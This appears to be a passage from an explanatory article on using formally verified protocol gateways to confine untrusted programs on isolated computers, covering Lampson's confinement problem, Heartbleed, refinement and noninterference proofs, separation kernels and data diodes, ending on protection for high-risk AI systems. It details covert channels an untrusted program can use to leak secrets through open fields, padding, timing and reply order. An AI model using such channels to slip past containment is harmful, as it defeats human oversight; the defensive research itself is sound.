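# Formally verified network protocols as a limit on what an isolated computer can communicate

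## What is the confinement problem, and what can a proof add to isolation?

A formally verified implementation of a network protocol is hardware or software that comes with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that it exchanges messages only in the ways the protocol allows. If such an implementation controls the only connection of an otherwise isolated computer, it limits what every program on that computer can communicate, including programs that nobody has inspected and programs written to steal data. The idea belongs to computer security research on the confinement problem, which is the problem of running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller.

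### Lampson's leaky service

The confinement problem gets its name from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson considered a customer who gives data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. Protection systems of the time could already stop the service from reading any other data of the customer's, but the service could still do its job badly or leak the data it was given to its owner. If it did its job badly, the customer could complain and show the wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak would generally leave no sign. Confinement means preventing such leaks, and Lampson wanted it to work for an arbitrary program. A confined program may fail to run properly, or get stuck while trying to escape, as long as it cannot leak data.

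Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. A service that keeps memory between calls can store the data until its owner calls it. It can write a permanent file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file and let the owner read it, or send a message to a process the owner controls. Less obviously, it can encode data in the customer's bill, because the owner has to get a copy. Even a tightly restricted form of bill can carry a few bits or tens of bits.

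Lampson credited the last two leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. The first uses the fact that some operating systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A service with only read permission can therefore open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Three such files, one for the data and two serving as clocks, carry a steady stream of bits. In the other leak, the service varies how much it computes between disk operations, and a second program on the same machine detects the resulting changes in the system's speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the message through reliably as long as the service has some effect on performance.

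These leaks use three kinds of channel. Storage channels are anything the operating system maintains that the service can write and an outsider can read. Lampson counted file locks among them. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as system load.

Lampson then looked for rules that would close all of these channels. One rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is enough if the program also keeps no memory between calls, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", since even asking the operating system to open a file counts as a call. A looser rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call others if each of them is either trusted or also confined. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and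 it has to guard every channel.

Lampson added two more rules for the legitimate and covert channels. The first, masking, requires the caller to determine everything the confined program puts into these channels. This can apply even to a bill. With industrial purchase orders, the customer computes the price from published specifications, and the vendor can refuse the job. The second, enforcement, requires the operating system to make the program's covert effects match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating dummy disk traffic. If that would use too many resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage can accept a limit on how many bits per second the covert channels carry.

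Operating systems later automated part of this scheme. Shapiro (2005) explained on a mailing list that in EROS, for example, one can compute whether a new subsystem will be confined at the moment it starts. Listing every leak is harder. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and presented his examples only as the full range he had thought of. A defence that blocks known leaks one at a time misses any that are not on its list. A proof about the boundary instead specifies which messages may leave and shows that no others do.

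### Why a connection remains

A more ordinary drawback of total isolation is that people want something from the machine, so they tend to connect it. Operators of industrial control networks, for example, traditionally kept them "air-gapped", with no link to the internet or other outside systems, but according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) modern operational demands have led to more and more connections. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies give the reasons as real-time analytics, predictive maintenance, and remote monitoring and administration. A computer that runs an untrusted program is in much the same position, because there is little point in running the program if nothing ever comes out of the computer.

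Some connection therefore remains, and to control what passes through it, the NCSC recommends a "known good" approach, in which a filter at the boundary lets through only traffic that matches a description of the expected structure and values. If a field contains base64-encoded text, a filter that checks only its length and format would let through any content, so the guidance advises decoding the field and checking the decoded value.

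Hardware can enforce some restrictions outright. A data diode, for example, is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. It does not restrict what the data contains, so a program behind an outward-pointing diode can still send anything out. The NCSC does not accept a diode followed by an ordinary software parser as a full solution for bringing in untrusted content, because the parser may have vulnerabilities of its own. Every gateway, the component between the untrusted program and the outside that forwards only what the protocol allows, may have vulnerabilities too, because it also contains software and programmers make mistakes.

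### A protocol and the parts that carry it out

A protocol specifies which messages can be exchanged, how each one is laid out in bytes, and which may follow which. A small example is the heartbeat extension to TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defines this extension, which lets one end of a connection check that the other is still there.

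A heartbeat message consists of one byte for its type (request or response), two bytes stating the length of the payload, the payload, which may be anything, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. A sender may have only one request in flight at a time, and the receiver of a request must send back an exact copy of the payload. If the stated length is too large for the message, the receiver must silently discard the message. If *L* is the total length of the message in bytes and *p* is the stated payload length, the padding has length *L* − *p* − 3. Since the padding must be at least 16 bytes, every valid message satisfies *p* ≤ *L* − 19.

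Implementing even this much takes several parts. A parser turns incoming bytes into fields and rejects messages that break the format, and a deparser turns fields back into bytes. A state machine tracks where the exchange stands, such as whether a request is in flight, and so determines what may come next. A driver, usually part of the operating system, hands finished messages to the network card, which puts them on the wire. Each part can have its own specification. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024), a study of programmable network switches, gives parsers and deparsers their own specifications and models built-in components such as the engine that replicates packets. The aim is to establish properties of a packet from when it enters the device until it leaves.

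A mistake in any of these parts can make a device send what its protocol never allowed. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the most popular open-source implementation of TLS, which became public in 2014. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. Suppose an attacker sends a 20-byte request with one byte of payload but a stated length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The padding would have to be −65,518 bytes long, so the receiver should discard the message. OpenSSL instead copied 65,535 bytes into its reply, starting with the real payload and continuing into adjacent memory. According to the OpenSSL release notes, quoted in Cyber Defense Magazine (2014), the bug exposed up to 64 kB of memory. The information site *The Heartbleed Bug* lists private keys among the secrets exposed and attributes the flaw to a programming mistake, not to the protocol's design.

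Programmers still make this mistake. In December 2025 MongoDB (2025) disclosed a flaw in its database server that security researchers nicknamed "Mongobleed". Length fields in the headers of compressed messages could be inconsistent, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-14847* (2025) explains that a client could use the mismatch to read data left in the server's memory without logging in. By 30 December attackers were reportedly exploiting the flaw, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in MongoDB Server* (2025).

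Leaks can also arise below the code that handles the protocol. Ethernet requires at least 46 bytes of data in each frame, so a driver has to pad shorter messages, and the rule for internet traffic is to pad them with zeros. CERT Coordination Center reported in *Network device drivers reuse old frame buffer data to pad packets* (2003) that many drivers instead used whatever an earlier frame had left behind. A 30-byte message would go out with 16 bytes of unrelated data attached. Depending on the device, those bytes came from the operating system's memory, the driver's own memory or a buffer on the network card. The leak would happen even if the software that composed the message was correct. A hostile program on an isolated machine could presumably use such a flaw on purpose, by leaving data where the driver would pick it up.

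### Testing, proof and what a proof rests on

Testing runs an implementation on chosen inputs and checks the results. The faulty OpenSSL would have passed any test suite whose heartbeat requests all gave correct lengths. A single request that overstated the length of its payload would have exposed the bug, but someone had to think of trying one. Nobody can test every input, because there are about 10^48 possible payloads of just 20 bytes. Fuzzing, which runs a program on random or malformed inputs, covers more cases but still not all of them.

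A proof establishes, under stated assumptions, that an implementation matches its specification on every input. In *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems*, a paper on communications for nuclear command, Wick (2020) describes using tests to check those assumptions and whether the specification means what everyone else takes it to mean. Wick's company, Galois, therefore recommends comparing cryptographic code with well-known implementations even after proving it correct.

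A specification is a mathematical statement of which traces a system may produce, where a trace is a sequence of inputs and outputs observable at the system's boundary. A specification of the heartbeat protocol would include the trace in which a request with payload "a" gets the response "a", and the trace in which a request with an impossible length gets no response. It would exclude every trace in which one byte of payload goes in and 65,535 come out. An implementation refines the specification if the specification allows every trace the implementation can produce. A proof of refinement would have ruled out Heartbleed without anyone having to imagine the attack. Most protocol documents are written in English and are too loose for such a proof, so Wick asks protocol designers to also supply an executable specification, a precise description that a machine can run.

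People or AI systems can write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), Lean or Isabelle. A small kernel in the program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. People still need to check whether the specification is correct and what assumptions the theorem depends on.

The trusted computing base is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not establish, and it can be large. Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Protocols to Code*, verified a router for SCION, a redesigned internet architecture that Swiss banks use for clearing payments. They proved properties of the router's source code and assumed that the compiler, the language's runtime system, the operating system and the hardware were correct. They also assumed the correctness of 2,400 lines of unproved specifications for outside libraries, their two verification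 tools, and a short hand translation between those tools. Such a proof would not have ruled out the Ethernet padding leak, because the correctness of drivers and network cards is one of its assumptions. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, assumed much less for a small device by covering the application, drivers, compiler and processor in a single Coq proof.

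When the aim is confinement, the proof is about the gateway. The untrusted program behind it can remain unexamined, like Lampson's arbitrary service, as long as every path from inside to outside runs through the verified gateway.

### Three claims

"The protocol has been verified" can mean that the protocol is well designed, that the code follows it, or that the code does nothing else. The SCION project established all three and found errors in the process.

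SCION is well designed if its rules achieve their purpose. Each packet carries its own route, and Pereira and colleagues proved that packets travel only along authorized routes and never cross the same link twice, even when attackers hold the secret keys of some of the networks involved. Along the way they found five attacks on the protocol, one of which let an attacker fabricate arbitrary routes. Even a flawless implementation of the earlier rules would have forwarded that attacker's packets.

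Whether the code follows the protocol is a separate question. The router consists of about 4,700 lines of Go that another team had written and tuned for speed. Verification found thirteen previously unknown issues, including missing bounds checks (the same kind of mistake as Heartbleed) and incorrect error handling. The developers' continuous code reviews, testing and fuzzing had missed all thirteen.

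To show that the code does nothing else, the project treated each sending operation as needing a permit. The protocol model issues a permit for a particular packet at a particular point in the exchange, and sending the packet uses it up. Verification fails if any line of the program could send a packet without the matching permit. This step exposed a critical bug. The router did not reject packets that both came from and were addressed to its own internal network, which the protocol forbids.

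Either of the last two claims can be true without the other. A router could forward every packet correctly, and pass every test of its forwarding, while also sending a copy of each packet to an unauthorized recipient. A router that never sent anything would be useless but would do nothing forbidden, so it would be acceptable to someone who wants to contain an untrusted program. Confinement depends on the code at the boundary following its protocol and doing nothing else, not on the authorized routes that protect SCION's users.

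A proof that a program does "nothing else" covers only the behavior its specification describes. SCION's specification covers which operations the router may perform, with what contents and in what order, but not their exact timing. A router could therefore satisfy it while varying its delays to signal a secret, much like the last leak on Lampson's list. The heartbeat protocol has a different gap. Its padding is supposed to be random and the receiver has to ignore it, so a program free to choose those 16 bytes could fill them with 128 bits of encrypted data, which an observer without the key could not distinguish from random padding.

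## How is "this protocol and nothing more" stated as a theorem?

A correct proof can still leave gaps, such as the SCION router's unconstrained timing or the heartbeat message's unconstrained padding. Whether it does depends on the exact form of the theorem, and a small made-up protocol shows how. In this example, an isolated computer has a temperature sensor and one connection to the outside. Someone outside sends requests, each containing a 16-bit identifier for matching replies to requests. The computer may answer each request with a 16-bit identifier and an 8-bit reading, at most once a second. An untrusted program composes the replies, and a gateway forwards the ones that follow the protocol.

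### Traces and inclusion

A trace of this system lists the messages that cross the boundary, with their times. Write req(*i*) for a request with identifier *i*, and rep(*j*, *r*) for a reply with identifier *j* and reading *r*. Here is one trace:

0.0 s req(4107); 0.2 s rep(4107, 21); 1.5 s req(4108); 1.7 s rep(4108, 22)

The specification is the set *P* of all traces that obey three rules:

1. A reply answers the most recent request, and no request gets more than one reply.
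2. Successive replies are at least one second apart.
3. A reply consists of exactly 24 bits: an identifier from 0 to 65,535 and a reading from 0 to 255.

Let *T* be the set of all traces the real system can produce, whatever the program inside tries and whatever requests arrive. The theorem is *T* ⊆ *P*, which expresses "nothing more" because it means that the protocol permits every trace the system can produce. The reverse, *P* ⊆ *T*, would mean that the system can do everything the protocol permits, which containment doesn't require. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the same formula to define when a system satisfies a property of traces, so for such properties satisfaction and refinement are the same relation.

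Because there are infinitely many traces, proofs usually describe the specification as a state machine. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) defines a state machine by a condition on the first state and a condition on each pair of successive states. The sensor's machine keeps track of the latest request, whether it is still unanswered, and the time of the last reply. A reply is a legal step only if a request is waiting and a second has passed since the last reply. The proof relates the gateway's memory to this state and shows that every step of the gateway preserves the relation. By induction, traces of every length are then in *P*.

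The real system sends and receives bytes or voltages, while the specification describes requests and replies, so the theorem also needs a translation α from the first to the second. It becomes α(*T*) ⊆ *P*. Lamport and Schneider give the example of a specification about characters on a screen and an implementation that has only pixels. The translation deserves as much scrutiny as the rules, because the theorem does not restrict anything that α discards. For example, if α read only the first 24 bits of each outgoing frame, the Ethernet padding leak would translate into a legal trace.

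### Safety and liveness

The three rules for the sensor only forbid things. Computer scientists call such a property a safety property. Any violation occurs within a finite time, and nothing later can undo it. Formally, *S* is a safety property if every trace outside *S* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *S*. For the sensor, a beginning that contains two replies half a second apart is an example. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file.

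A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request. *L* is a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to a trace in *L*. However long a request has waited, a reply could still come, so no finite observation proves a violation. Every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, a result that Clarkson and Schneider credit to Alpern and Schneider.

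Containment needs safety but not liveness, so a router that never sends anything would be acceptable. State machines suit this because their step conditions define which steps are allowed without requiring any to occur. Lamport and Schneider add a separate condition when they want to require a system to act.

A program that is allowed not to answer can still leak information, though, by answering some requests and ignoring others in a pattern that an accomplice outside can read. Requiring an eventual reply would not help much, since the program could still delay for any length of time. A deadline such as "every request gets a reply within two seconds" would help, and it is a safety property because the violation is final once two seconds have passed without a reply. But the gateway then has to send something itself whenever the program stalls, much as Lampson's operating system generated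 dummy disk traffic.

### The free identifier

The three rules allow any identifier in a reply. If the untrusted program has obtained a 128-bit encryption key, it can send the key out 16 bits at a time in the identifiers of eight replies, which take as little as seven seconds. Every trace this produces is in *P*, so the theorem is true and its proof is correct even though the key has leaked.

Whoever wrote the rules presumably expected the computer to copy the identifier from the request. A fourth rule makes that explicit:

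4. The identifier in a reply equals the identifier in the request it answers.

The gateway now has to remember one identifier and compare it with the one in the reply. This applies Lampson's masking rule to a single field, since the party outside determines that field's contents. The exact wording of rule 1 also matters, because if a reply could answer any outstanding request, the program could choose among the waiting identifiers, and the choice would carry information. Even with all four rules, the program controls the reading and has some control over when and whether to reply, so the channel has less capacity but is still open.

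The general problem is known as the refinement paradox. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) gives "set *v* to *h*" as a legitimate refinement of "choose *v* from *T*", where *T* is here a set of values. If *v* is visible and *h* is secret, the specification reveals nothing about *h*, but the implementation reveals its value. Clarkson and Schneider use the example of a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit has fewer behaviours, so it refines the original even though it leaks the secret.

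*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) shows that the problem also arises in methods without an explicit notion of refinement, such as Coq. A Coq specification can describe a value abstractly while the implementation represents it in more detail. If several representations stand for the same abstract value, a malicious developer can store information in the choice among them and use it to alter later results. Refinement generally preserves safety properties but often fails to preserve security properties.

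In *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, McIver and Morgan object to the word "paradox" because refinement doesn't preserve speed either, and nobody finds that paradoxical. They also calculate that a program free to choose a visible value from a set *L* can reveal at most log₂|*L*| bits of a secret, or the whole secret if that is smaller. The sensor's identifier has 65,536 possible values, so the limit is log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits per reply, which is the rate the key thief achieved.

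An open choice in a specification can mean either that the programmer may pick whichever option is convenient or that something unpredictable will decide while the system runs. Neither reading is safe if an adversary gets to decide. McIver and Morgan describe an insider acting as a "mole", who encodes secrets in the choices that the system leaves open. They cite the computer scientist Roscoe's remark that it would take a "high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. Anyone writing a specification for containment should therefore assume that the untrusted program makes every open choice. Trace inclusion is still useful under that assumption because it puts an upper bound on what the program can signal. The program can only choose among traces in *P*, and no refinement can add a trace to *P*.

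Researchers have proposed several ways to make refinement preserve secrecy. Roscoe proposed requiring determinism, which leaves no choices to abuse. Another approach is to specify probabilities. In McIver and Morgan's model, only a fair coin flip refines a fair coin flip, whereas "always heads" refines a free choice between heads and tails. A specification that is only a set of traces can't require the heartbeat padding to be random, so it can only allow every value.

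Morgan's solution represents the observer's ignorance as a set *H*, which contains every value the secret *h* could have given what the observer has seen. A refinement may add values to *H* but may not remove any. "Choose *v*" leaves *H* unchanged, while "set *v* to *h*" reduces it to a single value, so replacing the first with the second no longer counts as a refinement.

### Noninterference

One can also state secrecy directly. Rushby (1981), in *Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed proving that a shared machine looks to each of its users exactly like an ideal machine that serves that user alone. The standard definition, Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, similarly requires that what an observer sees does not depend on what happens in the parts of the system that are secret from that observer.

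Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a formal version. A machine starts in state *s*₀ and performs a sequence of actions α. Every action belongs to a domain, such as "inside" or "outside", and a policy lists which domains may influence which others. The function purge(α, *v*) deletes from α all actions by domains that may not influence *v*. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action *a*,

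output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*)

Here run gives the state after a sequence of actions, and dom(*a*) is the domain that performs *a*. The equation requires that when the observer performs *a*, the output is the same as if the forbidden domains had never done anything. In the sensor example, suppose an action inside the computer loads the encryption key, and *a* is a request from outside. The first three rules allow the program to reply with an identifier taken from the key. Deleting the action that loaded the key changes the identifier, so the equation fails.

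Checking the equation for every possible sequence of actions is impractical, but Rushby proves that it holds for all of them if three conditions hold for single steps. The conditions use a relation between states that "look the same" to an observer. First, if two states look the same, the observer's actions must produce the same output in both. Second, if the same action happens in two states that look the same, the resulting states must also look the same. Third, an action by a domain that may not influence the observer must leave the state looking the same to the observer. A proof assistant can check these conditions one type of action at a time.

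Noninterference has a different logical form from the sensor's rules, because a single trace isn't enough to show whether the system leaks the key. For example, the first three rules allow the trace in which req(7) gets the answer rep(41213, 21). The identifier 41213 reveals nothing about the key if the computer would have sent it whatever the key was, but if it is the first 16 bits of the key, it reveals those bits. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the system would have done with a different key, which is a fact about other traces.

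Clarkson and Schneider call a property of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property *P* is a set of traces, and a system with trace set *T* satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of trace sets, each representing one acceptable system, and a system satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**. Removing traces from *T* can make a system violate a hyperproperty it used to satisfy, which can't happen with an ordinary property.

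Lamport and Schneider explain when this happens by writing noninterference in two ways. In the sensor example, they come to roughly this:

- For every two runs with the same requests, one with the secret actions and one without, the replies are the same.
- For every run with secret actions, there exists a run with the same requests, without the secret actions, that has the same replies.

The "there exists" and "for every" versions are equivalent for a deterministic system but not for a system with open choices, as the first three sensor rules show. Those rules allow any identifier, so whatever identifiers appear when the key is present could also have appeared without it. The "there exists" version is therefore true of the specification. It is false of the program that sends the key, because refinement has removed the runs that made it true. The "for every" version is already false of the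 specification, so checking it would have revealed the problem before anyone wrote code.

A statement about all runs stays true when some runs are removed, so a hyperproperty that uses only "for every" still holds after refinement. If it also uses "there exists", Lamport and Schneider can guarantee this only when the new system is equivalent to the old one. Using set theory, Clarkson and Schneider similarly find that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that still hold when any of the traces are removed. One of these is observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to an outside observer.

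But strict noninterference is too strong for most containment. If nothing inside could influence what the outside sees, the sensor could not report the temperature. Rushby (1992) therefore studied policies in which information may flow only through an intermediary. The example is an encryption device with a "red" side that holds plain text and a "black" side that faces the network. Message bodies pass through the encryption unit, and headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them. Red may influence black only through these two components.

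A policy of this kind rules out any route around the gateway, but it doesn't restrict what the gateway lets through. Rushby notes that specifying the components is a separate problem. A corrupt program on the red side could still hide data in headers, much as the sensor program hid a key in identifiers. Containment therefore needs one result about the routes and another about the messages. If the gateway itself holds secrets, containment also needs a stronger property such as information-preserving refinement, under which the implementation reveals nothing beyond what its specification reveals.

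### Where the observer stands

All these definitions depend on what the observer can see, and it is easy to leave something out. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. One thread may send messages to a second, but the second may not send anything back. Messages wait in the receiver's queue. If the queue is full, the specification discards the message without notifying the sender, but one implementation returns an error to the sender.

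That error creates a channel in the forbidden direction, because the receiver can signal ones and zeros to the sender by emptying its queue or leaving it full. An ordinary refinement proof may still succeed. If the relation between implementation and specification compares only the messages in the queues and ignores error codes, the leaky version refines the specification. This is the problem of a translation that discards too much, and it arises even though the specification is secure.

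The same implementation has a subtler leak. It counts attempts to send a message to a thread, adding one to the counter before checking whether the sender has permission and subtracting one if not. A denied call leaves the counter unchanged once it completes, so a proof that compares only completed calls doesn't rule out this leak. But a thread on another processor core can read the counter during the call and learn that someone tried to send.

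Sun and colleagues deal with both leaks by matching individual steps of the implementation and the specification. An implementation step may change what an observer can distinguish only if the matching specification step does too, and the security policy must treat the two steps alike. Using this method in Isabelle, they found that two covert channels known from single-core ARINC 653 also exist in the multicore version, and then proved a corrected mechanism secure. Their observer could not see timing.

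The position of the observer also matters for network protocols. *From C to Interaction Trees* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2019) verifies a small server written in C. When a client sends a message of fixed size, the server replies with the message it had stored and stores the new one for the next client. The specification, written in Coq, describes a server that handles one client at a time. At each turn, the server either accepts a new connection or picks an existing one, on which it receives a message and sends back the stored one.

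A server that worked this way would keep clients waiting, so the C program handles many connections at once. The network can also delay messages and reorder them across connections, though bytes on a single connection stay in order. Koh and colleagues therefore put their observer at the far end of the network. For any trace *t* at the server, let *D*(*t*) be the set of traces that clients could see after this delay and reordering. The theorem, which they call network refinement, is that for every trace *t* of the implementation, each trace in *D*(*t*) is also in *D*(*u*) for some trace *u* of the specification.

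Under this theorem, the server can't reply before it has received a complete message, invent a value, or reply to a client that has sent nothing. It also can't give two clients the same stored message if it received that message only once. It may stop at any moment, because a client can't distinguish a dead server from a network that has begun to drop everything. It may also answer an earlier request after a later one, because the network could have swapped the replies. The theorem is thus a safety theorem that allows any behavior the clients could attribute to the network.

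Those allowances are reasonable for an ordinary server, but they leave a gap in containment. A malicious server with replies ready for two clients could choose which to send first according to a secret bit and still satisfy the theorem, because the network could have produced either order. With eight clients waiting, there are 40,320 possible orders, enough to encode just over 15 bits. Someone tapping the cable next to the server would see the order directly. On a quiet network that rarely reorders messages, clients could probably work out most of it by comparing when their replies arrived.

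A containment theorem should therefore describe traces that record messages at the point where they leave the verified part, in order and with their times. The traces in Koh and colleagues' theorem record connections and bytes but no times, so a server could pause for any length of time between replies and still satisfy the theorem. The sensor's traces do include times, because the once-a-second rule can't be stated without them, but that rule sets only a minimum gap. The program can still signal a zero by waiting 1.1 seconds and a one by waiting 1.2 seconds.

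## Where does the verified part sit when the program inside is untrusted?

The theorem about the temperature sensor assumed that every reply passes through the gateway and that the program inside cannot tamper with the gateway. Whether that is true depends on how the designers arrange the machine. They can verify all the software on it, so that nothing untrusted runs, or they can leave most of the software unverified and put a small verified gateway between it and the outside.

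### Two designs, two theorems

One example of a fully verified device is the small one that Erbsen and colleagues covered with a single Coq proof. Let *c* be the code of such a device, and let Traces(*c*, *i*) be the set of traces it can produce when inputs *i* arrive from outside. With *P* as the set of permitted traces and α as the translation from bytes to messages, the theorem is:

For every *i* and every *t* in Traces(*c*, *i*), α(*t*) ∈ *P*.

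The code is a constant here. If someone changes the application, the theorem says nothing about the new version until someone repairs the proof.

Now let *g* be a gateway, *u* an untrusted program, and *g* ∥ *u* the machine on which both run. The theorem becomes:

For every program *u*, every *i* and every *t* in Traces(*g* ∥ *u*, *i*), α(*t*) ∈ *P*.

The designers fix the gateway *g* before anyone chooses the program *u*, so an attacker may study the gateway's source code and write *u* to defeat it. The reverse order, "for every program there is a gateway that contains it", would be a much weaker result, since the designers would have to know the program before they built the gateway.

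Nobody can examine all programs one at a time, but the proof doesn't require it. It can be split into two statements about *m*, a timed sequence of byte strings that a program might hand to the gateway:

- Mediation: for every *u*, every *i* and every *t* in Traces(*g* ∥ *u*, *i*), there is some *m* such that *g* alone, given *m* and *i*, could produce *t*.
- Filtering: for every *m*, every *i* and every *t* that *g* could produce from them, α(*t*) ∈ *P*.

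The filtering statement doesn't refer to programs, but it covers even those that adapt their messages to the requests they receive, because whatever a program sends is one of the sequences *m*. In the sensor example, a program can offer 2^24 = 16,777,216 different replies of the right length, and any number of the wrong length. If a request is waiting and a second has passed since the last reply, the gateway accepts only the 256 replies that have the right identifier, one for each possible reading. Otherwise it accepts none.

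The mediation statement is that every path from inside to outside passes through the verified part, a condition called complete mediation. Whether this holds depends on the rest of the machine, including its memory, wiring and operating system, so verifying the gateway's own code does not prove it.

A fully verified device has no adversary inside, so gaps in its specification are less dangerous. An honest programmer has no reason to put an encryption key in an identifier whose value the specification leaves open. However, every piece of software on the device needs a proof, which rules out anything like an ordinary Linux system. The gateway design can contain software of any size, but it must treat every choice that *P* leaves open as a channel.

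### Separated parts and trusted mediators

The gateway design grew out of a problem with operating systems for military secrets. Designers had hoped to put everything that mattered for security into one kernel, the core of the operating system, so that they could prove the kernel secure and ignore the rest. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) explained why this had not worked. Such a kernel typically enforced one policy on the whole machine that let information flow from less secret to more secret places but never back.

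Ordinary services had to break that policy. A print spooler, for example, reads files of every classification, so it has to run at the highest level. The policy then forbids it to delete a less secret file after printing it, because deletion counts as writing to a lower level. The usual remedy was to exempt the spooler as a "trusted process". Security then depended on every exempted program as well as the kernel, and nobody had specified precisely what requirements those programs had to meet.

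The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve everything going down. Its kernel allowed only upward flow, so trusted processes had to bypass the kernel to send messages down. Rushby quotes a finding that verifying those processes "has consumed far more resources than originally planned".

Rushby proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate machines. Each user gets a private computer whose only connection is a line to a shared file server. If files are the only thing users share, the file server is the only component that needs verifying, because no other path connects one user to another. The server runs a single program, and its requirements are specific to its job. Security then comes partly from physical separation and partly from a few trusted components that mediate between the machines.

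Because a computer for every component would usually cost too much, Rushby also proposed the separation kernel, which divides one processor into compartments that behave like separate machines joined by known wires. A program should be unable to detect that it is running in a compartment rather than on its own machine. The kernel leaves the enforcement of any policy about secrets to the mediators.

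The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, had already built a separation kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied only about 5,000 words of memory, mostly because its designers left so much out. Each compartment had a fixed region of memory, and each device belonged permanently to one compartment. The designers banned direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor's protection hardware. Compartments took turns, and each ran until it yielded the processor.

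That last simplification lets an untrusted program signal to a program in another compartment, because the second program can measure how long it waited. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008), a later account of the same approach, describes this channel. Reducing it generally requires a fixed schedule, but a flexible one often performs better.

### Proof of separability

A separation kernel has to allow some channels and exclude all others. This is awkward to prove directly, and it would be easier to prove that there are no channels at all. Rushby therefore suggested cutting the permitted channels first, then proving that none remain. In software, a permitted channel from compartment A to compartment B is some shared object X that A writes and B reads. Cutting it means replacing X with X1 wherever A uses it and with X2 wherever B uses it. If A and B are then completely isolated,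 X was the only channel between them.

To prove isolation, suppose there are two compartments, red and black. Let red(*s*) be the part of the machine's state *s* that red would see on a private machine of its own, and define black(*s*) likewise. Whenever the processor executes an operation for red and moves from state *x* to state *y*, two equations must hold:

red(*y*) = op(red(*x*)) and black(*y*) = black(*x*)

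Here op is the operation as it would work on red's private machine. The equations require that an operation executed for red changes red's view exactly as op would and leaves black's view unchanged. There are four more conditions: a red device may change red's view only in a way that depends on the device's activity and red's previous view; other devices may not change it at all; red's outputs must depend only on red's view; and so must the next operation the processor executes for red. Rushby called the method "proof of separability".

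An older method, information flow analysis, labelled every variable red or black and rejected any operation for red that accessed black data. It could not verify the operation that switches the processor from red to black, because that operation must save red's registers and load black's. Proof of separability compares values instead of labels, so it can show that the switch is harmless. However, none of the six conditions covers timing.

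### The encryption controller

The encryption device from Rushby's later work on noninterference already appears in the 1981 paper, and it shows how separation reduces what needs proving. The device sits between a private network and a public one and works in these steps:

1. The red side receives a packet from the private network and splits it into a header and data.
2. It sends the data to the encryption unit, which encrypts it and passes it to the black side.
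3. It sends the header, unencrypted, to the bypass.
4. The bypass checks the header and passes it to the black side.
5. The black side joins the header to the encrypted data and transmits the packet.

If all of this is one program on an ordinary operating system, any part of it could copy plain text to the black side, through a bug or malicious code. Rushby (2008) points out that the proof would then have to cover the operating system, the network software and the application to establish one fairly simple property.

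With four separated components, the red and black sides can run anything, including a commodity operating system. The remaining proof obligations are that no path leads from red to black except through the encryption unit and the bypass, that the encryption unit encrypts everything it sends on, and that the bypass passes only plausible headers at a low rate. The bypass can be very simple. It doesn't even need to carry whole headers, because the black side can build new ones from the destination and a few other essentials. If the destination is a 32-bit address and the bypass accepts any value, a hostile red side can leak 32 bits of plain text per packet. Restricting the bypass to 16 known destinations reduces the leak through the address to 4 bits per packet.

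The connections must be designed as carefully as the components. If the black side could read all of the bypass's memory, it could collect raw text from the buffer where the red side put it, before any check. Each connection therefore gives access only to a specified area, which Rushby calls a port. An eavesdropper on the wire from the red side to the bypass would be just as harmful, because the red side can't be trusted to send only headers. An eavesdropper on the wires from the bypass and the encryption unit to the black side would do no harm.

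The untrusted black side is outside the mediators and can transmit frames that no protocol allows. But it can reveal only what it has received, which is encrypted data, checked headers, and the sizes and arrival times of both. As long as the separation holds, untrusted code beyond the gateway does not increase what the red side can leak. However, "this protocol and nothing more" is true at the mediators' outputs but not necessarily on the cable.

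### One-way links

The simplest gateway is a data diode, which must point inward to limit what an untrusted program can send. In *flexHEG*, a talk on security hardware, Davidad wants protective mechanisms for very high-risk AI systems to work in this configuration.

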